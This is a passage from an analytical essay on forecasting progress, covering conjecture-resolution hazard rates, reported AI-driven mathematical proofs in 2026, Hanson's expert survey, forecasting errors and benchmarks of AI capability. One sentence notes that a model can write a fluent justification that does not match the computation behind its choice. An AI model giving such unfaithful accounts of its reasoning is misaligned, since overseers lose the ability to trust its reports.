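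Bergal reports a slower rate in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. Bergal's research group, AI Impacts, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical statistics. For each age, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open were then settled, so unsolved problems count for as long as they have been open. On the fitted curve, half the conjectures were settled within 117 years, which implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year. Both studies used Wikipedia, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation.

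With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is

P(still open after t years) = exp(−λt)

At 1% a year, half of all conjectures are settled when exp(−0.01·t) = 0.5, which gives t = 0.693/0.01, or 69 years.

| Years since posed | Still open at 1% a year | Still open at 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% |
| 167 (the Riemann hypothesis in 2026) | 19% | 37% |
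| 300 | 5% | 17% |

Suppose a conjecture has already been open for s years. The chance that it stays open for another t years is exp(−λ(s + t)) divided by exp(−λs), which is exp(−λt). The s cancels, so if the model is right, a problem's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open. A problem posed last year would have the same chance of being solved in the next decade as one posed in 1859.

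This is easy to forget when making a forecast. Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being settled by 2024. They say this figure allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone gives the same chance over the 53 years after 1971, when the problem was posed. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, so the chance for the remaining twelve was only 11%.

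### Doubts about the constant rate

A conjecture often becomes famous because it resists proof. Hisano and Sornette suspect that Wikipedia leaves out many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades. Their data fitted the theory well only after they removed waits of under 20 years. The true rate for ordinary conjectures is therefore probably higher than 1%. However, Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which could make the estimate too high.

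The number of mathematicians has also grown. Hisano and Sornette found that the rate at which new conjectures appeared grew by 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. At 2% a year, a workforce grows about sevenfold in a century. If a problem's chance of being solved rises in proportion, a problem with a 1% chance today had about a 0.14% chance a hundred years ago, and a past average underestimates the present chance. The chance may have risen less if the additional mathematicians spread out over the additional conjectures, though famous problems probably attracted more than their share of them.

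Other curves fit almost as well. A lognormal distribution, for example, implies a hazard rate that falls from about 1% at an age of 67 years to 0.5% at 300, so an old problem would be somewhat further from a solution than a younger one. Hisano and Sornette could not rule this out with so few data. Even if the rate for the whole list were constant, the rates for individual problems might not be. Easy problems are solved early, which leaves the hard ones and lowers the overall rate, while new knowledge may raise it by bringing every remaining problem closer to a solution. These two effects could cancel. A problem's age is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to being solved, but these records cannot show that age has no predictive value.

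### The proofs of 2026

If each famous problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, solutions should come one at a time and far apart. The seven Millennium Prize problems are a fair test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved. At that rate, one or two would have been solved by 2025, and one was. In 2026, two of the remaining six were solved within three months. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved on 20 November. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year was about 1 in 700.

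Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast on Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. A median of 2035 implies a hazard rate of nearly 8% a year, which is well above the historical 1% but was still too low.

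Looking only at famous successes would exaggerate the change, because people rarely announce failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described AI's results up to April as scattered successes among many unreported failures. A few projects did report how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* covers two such projects by Google DeepMind, which used problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 harder Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and produced 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

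| Reported in 2026 | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems | 4 solved | 0.6% |
| May, Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| September, best of five systems | 68 selected Erdős problems | 2 solved | 3% |
| October, OpenAI | About 4,000 research problems | 372 solved or substantially advanced | 9% |

The problem sets differ, so the last column does not show a trend, and other reports count more results in OpenAI's release. But at a 1% annual hazard rate, 4,000 problems would yield about 40 solutions a year, and one model produced several times that in a single round of testing. Most problems remained unsolved, including 63 of the 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős*, even after extra attempts. Chance also mattered, since the systems solved two of the conjectures in only one of three tries.

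### Near all along, or a better tool

Some of these problems had been close to being solved for years without anyone knowing it. While testing its 700 Erdős problems, DeepMind's team found that nine had already been solved and the solutions forgotten. Other problems had hardly been attempted. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, found that the entries for 47% of its conjectures had no links or references. Such a problem can stay open for decades because nobody makes a serious attempt, as with Feynman's tiny page of text.

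The history of the Riemann hypothesis, which has not stayed open through neglect, is better evidence that a problem can be closer to a solution than it looks. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from Riemann's line. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it needed none and combined well-known ideas in ways nobody had noticed. Some of its techniques came from two of the mathematicians who later studied it. Most results in the same release took little computation to find. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, excluding failed attempts.

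The full proof looks less like a short step, since it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Alpöge wrote that it contains far more mathematics than he had once imagined necessary, and he expects others to simplify it greatly. By his timeline, he finished six weeks after OpenAI's October release, whose methods gave him a starting point. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a separate draft of over 900 pages, which Masullo says is far from ready. If it succeeds, it will show that people could also solve the problem without AI.

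The timing is the best evidence that a new tool made the difference. One old problem might turn out to be easy because it was always closer to a solution than it looked, but that cannot explain why problems from 1859, 1946 and 2000 were all resolved in the same half-year. The problems had not changed, but a machine could now search through many more combinations of known ideas. In its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. When a proof needs an unlikely combination of old concepts but no new one, it is much closer for a system that can test hundreds of combinations in a week than for a person who can test a few a year.

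So both explanations are partly right, because how far a mathematical problem is from a solution depends on the tools available. Many problems needed few new ideas but a long search, and AI raised the hazard rate for all of these at once. Traders seem to have reasoned this way. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He calls this an overreaction, but if each problem had its own fixed hazard rate, the news should not have moved the price.

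Nobody could tell beforehand which problems AI would be able to solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes 49 open problems that experts had graded for importance in advance. By the autumn, AI had solved five alone and helped people solve five more. Those ten were 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The numbers are small, and the experts graded importance rather than difficulty, but the most important problems were not clearly the last to be solved.

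### The matrix multiplication exponent

In one famous problem, mathematicians had a number that measured progress, but it was misleading. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and multiplying two of them in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method. He divided each matrix into four blocks and multiplied the matrices using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this inside every block reduces the total to about n^2.81 steps, because 2 to the power 2.81 is about 7.

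The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It cannot be below 2, because any method must produce all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and nobody had proved that it must be higher. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) recounts how the best known value fell over the decades and describes the upper and lower bounds that OpenAI's AI produced in the autumn of 2026.

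| Date | Best known exponent | Apparent distance, to 2 | True distance, to 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 0.376 | 0.126 |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 0.371 | 0.121 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.258 | 0.008 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In 2024 the exponent seemed to have fallen 63% of the way from 3 to 2. It had actually fallen 84% of the way to its lowest possible value, so the remaining distance was a third of what people thought. The pace was also misleading. The exponent fell by only about 0.004 between 1990 and 2024, and at that rate the remaining 0.121 would have taken roughly a thousand years. OpenAI's model closed the gap about two and a half years after the last human record.

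People could follow the new method quickly once they had seen it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it on 27 October. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a short, self-contained proof that repeats one identity block by block, as Strassen's does. This suggests that mathematicians could have understood the method decades earlier if someone had thought of it, though a short proof found afterwards doesn't mean that the original discovery was easy.

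Reaching 9/4 did not show that the search was over. Three other mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, proved that this kind of argument could go no lower, but a different kind might have. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can go lower. It shows that any faster algorithm would let someone repeatedly shrink a network that checks a list for repeated words, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum. For more than fifty years, researchers had measured their distance to a goal that does not exist. They could not have known the true distance until the lower limit was proved, seven weeks after that distance had shrunk to zero.

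## Researchers' estimates of how far AI had come

No single number has ever measured how far AI is from human level, the way the exponent measures progress in matrix multiplication. In 2012 Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how much of that distance their subfields had covered in the previous twenty years. Most said a tenth or less, which would leave centuries to go. That calculation assumes a steady pace, which is probably why several of the subfields have since advanced much faster than it implied.

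### Hanson's question

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, specializing in probability methods. At a 2012 conference on those methods, he was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges rated 26.7% of its descriptions as true and 7.9% as picking out something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson considered this a good result for a very hard problem, and guessed that his area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration.

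Over the next five years Hanson asked other people with about twenty years' experience how much of the distance their subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up or slowed down. At a steady pace, a subfield that covered 5% in twenty years would have 380 years to go, and one that covered 10% would have 180. Hanson concluded that at current rates there was probably at least a century to go, and perhaps a great many centuries.

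He wanted people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they could define it to include only what had gone well. For example, a subfield called "recognising faces with neural networks" would look successful partly because nobody would have named it if it had failed.

The table shows the answers he published and the wait each one implies, counted from the year of the answer. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* also lists these answers.

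| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability methods | 5–10% | None noticed | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
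| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision processing in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
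| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Kautz agreed with Faltings that computers had long since matched people at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey many rules at once, as when making a school timetable. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave no percentage but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

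Hanson met most of these people at conferences and talks, so they are not a random sample. Asking only veterans may also over-represent slow subfields, because researchers tend to leave a subfield once its main problems are solved.

All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 to 2016, soon after neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech. The answers about pace were therefore an early sign of a change that was not yet visible in the percentages, because they averaged over twenty years.

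### Why a second survey gave a tenth of the wait

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converted the answers from Hanson's respondents into waiting times from 2020. It divided twenty years by the share of the distance each respondent said had been covered in that time, then subtracted those twenty years and the years between the answer and 2020. The median was 372 years, the same as the result for Mitchell's answer of 5% (20 / 0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372). Four other people also said 5%, so the figure is typical of the sample, but the sample is only about fifteen informal answers.

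AI Impacts had asked a similar question in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace. Each person estimated how much of the distance their area had covered between where it stood when they started working in it and the point where software would have roughly human abilities at its tasks. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out four that put an area at or beyond human level. To estimate the years left after 2020 at the same pace, it divided each person's years in the area by the share covered, then subtracted those years and the four years from 2016 to 2020. The median was 36 years.

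| Group | People | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson suggested comparing the answers by experience in 2020, after pointing out that he had asked only veterans. Experience does seem to explain part of the gap, though a median of eight answers could easily be far off. The two groups also worked in different areas, as the 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson's sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

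Researchers who have been in the field longer may give longer estimates because much of the progress is recent. Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance to its goal between 1996 and 2011 and another 8% between 2011 and 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 10% in twenty years, and at that rate the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen 8% in five years, and at that rate it would take about 56. Both have described the progress they saw correctly, but the newcomer's estimate is the better forecast if the faster pace continues. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

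AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent advances, in which case the veterans' figure is better. Some people may give a round number such as 10% regardless of the period. Their answers would then imply progress four times as fast for someone with five years' experience as for someone with twenty.

Other answers in the 2016 survey suggest that respondents had not thought hard about the question. Those who judged machine learning as a whole implied that it would reach human level in 32 years, while those who judged a narrow subfield implied 44 years, even though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

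### The objection from exponential growth

In 2021 the AI researcher Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future of AI, argued that Hanson's extrapolation used the wrong scale. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to become $1 billion, but only 24 more to become $10 billion. If an investor aiming for $10 billion extrapolated from having a tenth of it after 217 years, they would expect to wait another 1,957 years, about eighty times too long. Counting factors of ten avoids this mistake, because the investor has already completed nine of the ten.

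The same reasoning applies to a subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. The table assumes that performance grows exponentially and that the expert judged the share by raw performance.

| Improvement rate k | Years left |
|---|---|
| Zero (the same amount of progress each year) | 380 |
| 3% | 75 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 30% | 10 |

Hanson's question did not specify a scale, so an answer of 5% could fit a wait of either almost four centuries or ten years. An expert who was already measuring progress in factors of ten would be right to extrapolate in a straight line.

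Xu and Shulman also projected past trends forward another 372 years. If the world economy grew by 3.5% a year, people would have at least 10^5 times as much money to spend on computing. If the price of computation kept falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar would buy 10^48 times as much of it. The largest AI training run would then use about 10^53 times as much computation as the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose training took roughly 10^23 operations.

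Ordinary computers could not perform the resulting 10^76 operations even with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. The number is also vastly more than evolution used to produce human brains. From this, Xu and Shulman concluded that human-level AI could not need 10^76 operations, and that the shares experts report must rise faster as computing grows. They compared this with chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of the history of animal evolution, though few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 99% of the way to human level.

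This is a strong argument against the 372-year figure, but a weaker one against shorter estimates. The veterans' 142 years implies about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman call "more arguable", though still extremely high. Their argument also depends on computation being the main thing AI lacked. If researchers were missing an essential idea, bigger computers alone might not have helped, and evolution's success would be little evidence of how soon anyone would find it.

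Later events have favoured Xu and Shulman on this point. In *What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how AI agents became good enough for substantial programming projects in late 2025. Sceptics had said this would need something new, such as an ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin saw no progress on any of these supposed obstacles. The best explanation he had found for the improvement was more data, computation and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

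Hanson's own forecast was less fixed in years than the 372-year figure implies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates, and that broadly capable AI would probably take longer. But elsewhere he measured the wait in doublings of the world economy, about twenty over three centuries. If computer copies of human brains arrived after ten doublings and made the economy double every month, he wrote, the remaining ten would take ten months.

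Hanson expected a faster economy to bring human-level AI sooner, but he thought it would require an enormous growth in resources. He had also suggested that better hardware leads to better algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas, so he could not easily answer Xu's objection by saying that computation is irrelevant. Xu sent him a draft of the objection and received no response. Two years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had said that it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would understand the problem better later.

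### The old answers checked in late 2026

Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At that pace, it would have covered only another 3.5% between 2012 and 2026. Over the same period, language would have covered another 13% by Cardie's estimate but only 5% by Kautz's.

The estimates for language were far too low. In 2013 Cardie's figure implied that AI would not reach human-level language ability until about 2093, and Kautz's later figure implied almost 2200. By late 2026 AI systems could hold long conversations, translate, summarise and answer difficult questions at least as well as most educated people. Wiblin reports that by July of that year they could often work from written instructions to complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. It is hard to name a language task on which AI has covered only a third of the distance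 from its 1993 level to human ability.

Mitchell's answer for analogy also looks far too low. Researchers in this subfield often used letter-string puzzles, such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" A critic of Hanson's method tried ten of these on an OpenAI model in the early 2020s and counted one wrong answer. Such puzzles test only a small part of analogy, and a better test is whether a system can notice a useful likeness between distant subjects. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which combined known ideas in ways that mathematicians had missed, suggests that AI can now do this, at least in mathematics.

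The estimate for robotic grasping is more debatable. Dollar's answer of under 1% would mean less than 0.6% of further progress since 2014, which is hard to believe given how much better robots have become at picking up unfamiliar objects. But robots are still much worse than human hands at handling soft, slippery or tangled things. Legault's answer of 5% for robotics as a whole implies another 2.5% by 2026. That is probably too low as well, though nobody has a measure that could settle it.

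The accuracy of Husfeldt's estimate for explanation depends on what the goal was. If it was for a computer to explain a subject clearly, progress of under 0.5% in twenty years was a very poor basis for predicting the next nine, because chatbots now do this for anyone who asks. If it was for an AI system to give the true reasons for its own output, the estimate is easier to defend, because a model can write a fluent justification that does not match the computation behind its choice. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows another difficulty, since it is certainly correct but, at 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read.

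Some of the other answers cannot be checked in this way. Shanahan's subfield, knowledge representation, tried to store facts in a form that programs could reason with. Language models now answer many of the questions those systems were meant to answer, but without an explicit store of facts, so one could say either that the field reached its goal or that other researchers reached it by a different method. Meese studied human vision, and his answer may have been about how well scientists understand it rather than how well machines see.

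Much of this progress came from large neural networks, which improved at language, analogy and programming together, whereas Hanson had treated each subfield as having its own distance to cover. A veteran researcher could correctly judge twenty years of work on analogy without being able to foresee that a language model would overtake it.

Hanson's forecast of at least a century has not strictly failed, because AI does not yet match people at everything. Wiblin describes a café and a shop where AI managers still struggled with staff, suppliers and paperwork in mid-2026. But the forecast assumed a steady pace, and that assumption has clearly proved wrong in the subfields with the best evidence.

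### Misjudged forecasts by insiders

Leading figures in a field have sometimes underestimated how close it was to success. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and nine years later a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly, and two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool.

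People remember and repeat these stories because the forecasters were wrong. Stories of the opposite mistake are also easy to find. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Livermore's physicists planned to reach fusion ignition by 2012 and did so about ten years late. All five researchers who gave *Wired* a date for the first assembler were too optimistic. An insider's pessimism is therefore not evidence that success is near.

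Forecasts collected before the results were known give a fairer test. In 2016, Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and she repeated the questions in 2022. Alexander graded both sets of answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 group did well on the milestones he could grade, with six dates too early and six too late. The 2022 group did badly. Nine milestones arrived before the predicted date and none after it, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

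Some of the errors in 2022 were about milestones that AI had already reached. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, and the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years. The experts were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the order they predicted and the order in which AI succeeded was only 0.1 to 0.2. Both groups thought that beating people at the video game Angry Birds would be among the first successes, but no AI had done it by 2023.

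Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and give much the same one whatever year they are asked. If the waiting times had been identical in both surveys, every predicted date would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and no change.

The 2016 experts were right about some tasks that were a few years away, but their forecast for one of the hardest tasks was forty years too late. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. The 2022 group expected this in 2037, but AI was doing it by 2026.

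Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

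Some forecasts have been more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its volunteer forecasters were about right on the previous year's benchmarks but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. People who know about their past errors can still repeat them. Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions".

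### How the expected dates have moved

Grace's surveys included two questions about human-level AI: when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | People | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
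| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for every occupation should not be later than the date for every task, yet researchers' answers in 2016 put it 77 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap in 2023 as a sign of how strongly wording affects the answers. The wording mattered far more than anything researchers learned between 2016 and 2022, when the date for every task moved by one year. That date then moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Part of that shift may come from a change in who answered, since Grace invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 and from only two before, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

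Critics also doubt that such surveys measure expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored the invitation suggests that busy senior people decline while junior ones reply. This might affect the forecast dates, because less experienced people gave much shorter estimates in 2016. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich adds that few respondents do a careful analysis. About 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, which AI Impacts considers normal or high for such a survey. AI Impacts also regards the forecasts as rough guesses.

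A newer survey used a different definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercial system had to

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and
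- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, on the same condition, chose 2047. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century would move the experts' even-odds date to roughly 2057.

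The definition and the respondents both changed between the survey that gave 2047 and the next, which gave 2050, so the later date does not show that experts had become more cautious. The second survey's panel had raised its forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 over the previous nine months. Its members were also slow to anticipate short-term progress. They expected the best AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but one model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. They answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

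People who work closest to the technology expect much earlier dates. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic, where they carried out the research, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Among the volunteers at the AI Futures Project, the median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

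AI company staff see unreleased models, so they have better information, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company or volunteer to forecast AI. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower goal than AGI, so a forecast of 2027 for the first does not directly conflict with a forecast of 2050 for the second. The two are still hard to reconcile unless two decades of other work would remain after AI research is automated.

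## How far the historical cases apply to AI

By most measures, AI now improves faster than machining, fusion or computer chips ever did. But none of those measures shows how far AI still is from doing everything a person can do. The historical cases are therefore more useful for judging whether AI's pace can last than for estimating when it might reach that point.

The historical cases combine capability and adoption, which can move at different speeds. Capability is what an AI system can do when used well, and adoption is how much people use it and reorganise their work around it. Several well-known arguments that AI will be slow apply mainly to adoption.

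### AI's measured pace

AI's best-documented rate of improvement is in the price of a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that it fell 13-fold each year, which is an improvement rate of about 256% and a tenfold time of eleven months. They calculate that this is four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) repeats one of their examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a doctoral-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question.

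*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures prices only since 2023, so the record is short. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, also warns that companies may have trained some models with the tests in mind, according to a Chinese article on the study (爱范儿, *AI智力进入大降价时代*, 2026). A falling price shows only that an existing ability is getting cheaper, but the remaining progress has to come in things that AI cannot yet do at any price.

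METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, gives a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

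This measure shows how far AI has left to go only if someone chooses a goal. Suppose the goal is a task that takes a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. That is 414 times as long as 4 hours 50 minutes, or 8.7 doublings away. All 8.7 doublings together would take two and a half years at the newer pace and five at the older one. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and nobody has shown that a system capable of a year-long software project could do everything else.

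AI can reach the maximum score on a test marked out of 100 while still far from the goal. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The top score rose 16-fold in thirteen months, but it can rise only another 2.4-fold, however good AI becomes.

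ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, is closer to its maximum score. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard set-up, and that Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. A test that models can nearly max out in eight months is little use for tracking progress over longer periods. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

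Not every measure of AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four and found no acceleration in one, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. WeirdML may be an exception because companies have not trained their models for its unusual conditions. If so, some of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of work they did train for.

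### Seven predictors compared

The table compares AI with the three historical cases. Its interaction row is the least certain, because nobody has measured the interaction parameter d for AI, fusion or assemblers.

| Predictor | Machining | Assemblers | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable measure | Good: the size of the error | None before a first machine works | Good for the fuel, but omits walls and tritium supply | Good for pace, but no agreed finish |
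| Intermediate payoff | Strong: each gain had buyers | Weak: the first steps have few uses | Weak: no electricity to sell until the end | Strong: companies sell each new model |
| Interaction between parts | High: many conflicts in milling machine patents | Probably high: neighbouring bonds affect one another | Probably high: stronger heating made tokamaks lose heat faster | Probably low in the software, high in workplaces |
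| Speed of trial | Moderate: cut, measure, rebuild the machine | Slow: each tool works once, in extreme cold | Slow: 40 years between JET and a larger tokamak | Minutes for code, months for a large model |
| Growth of inputs | Rose with each new group of customers | Tiny throughout | American budgets fell after the early 1980s | Very fast, though slowing |
| Proof of possibility | Hardly needed for small steps | Partial: ribosomes make only proteins | Strong: the Sun and hydrogen bombs | Strong for human level, none for far beyond it |
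| Tools that improve the tools | Yes, slowly | Only after the first assembler | Little: a reactor does not design the next one | Yes, and increasingly |

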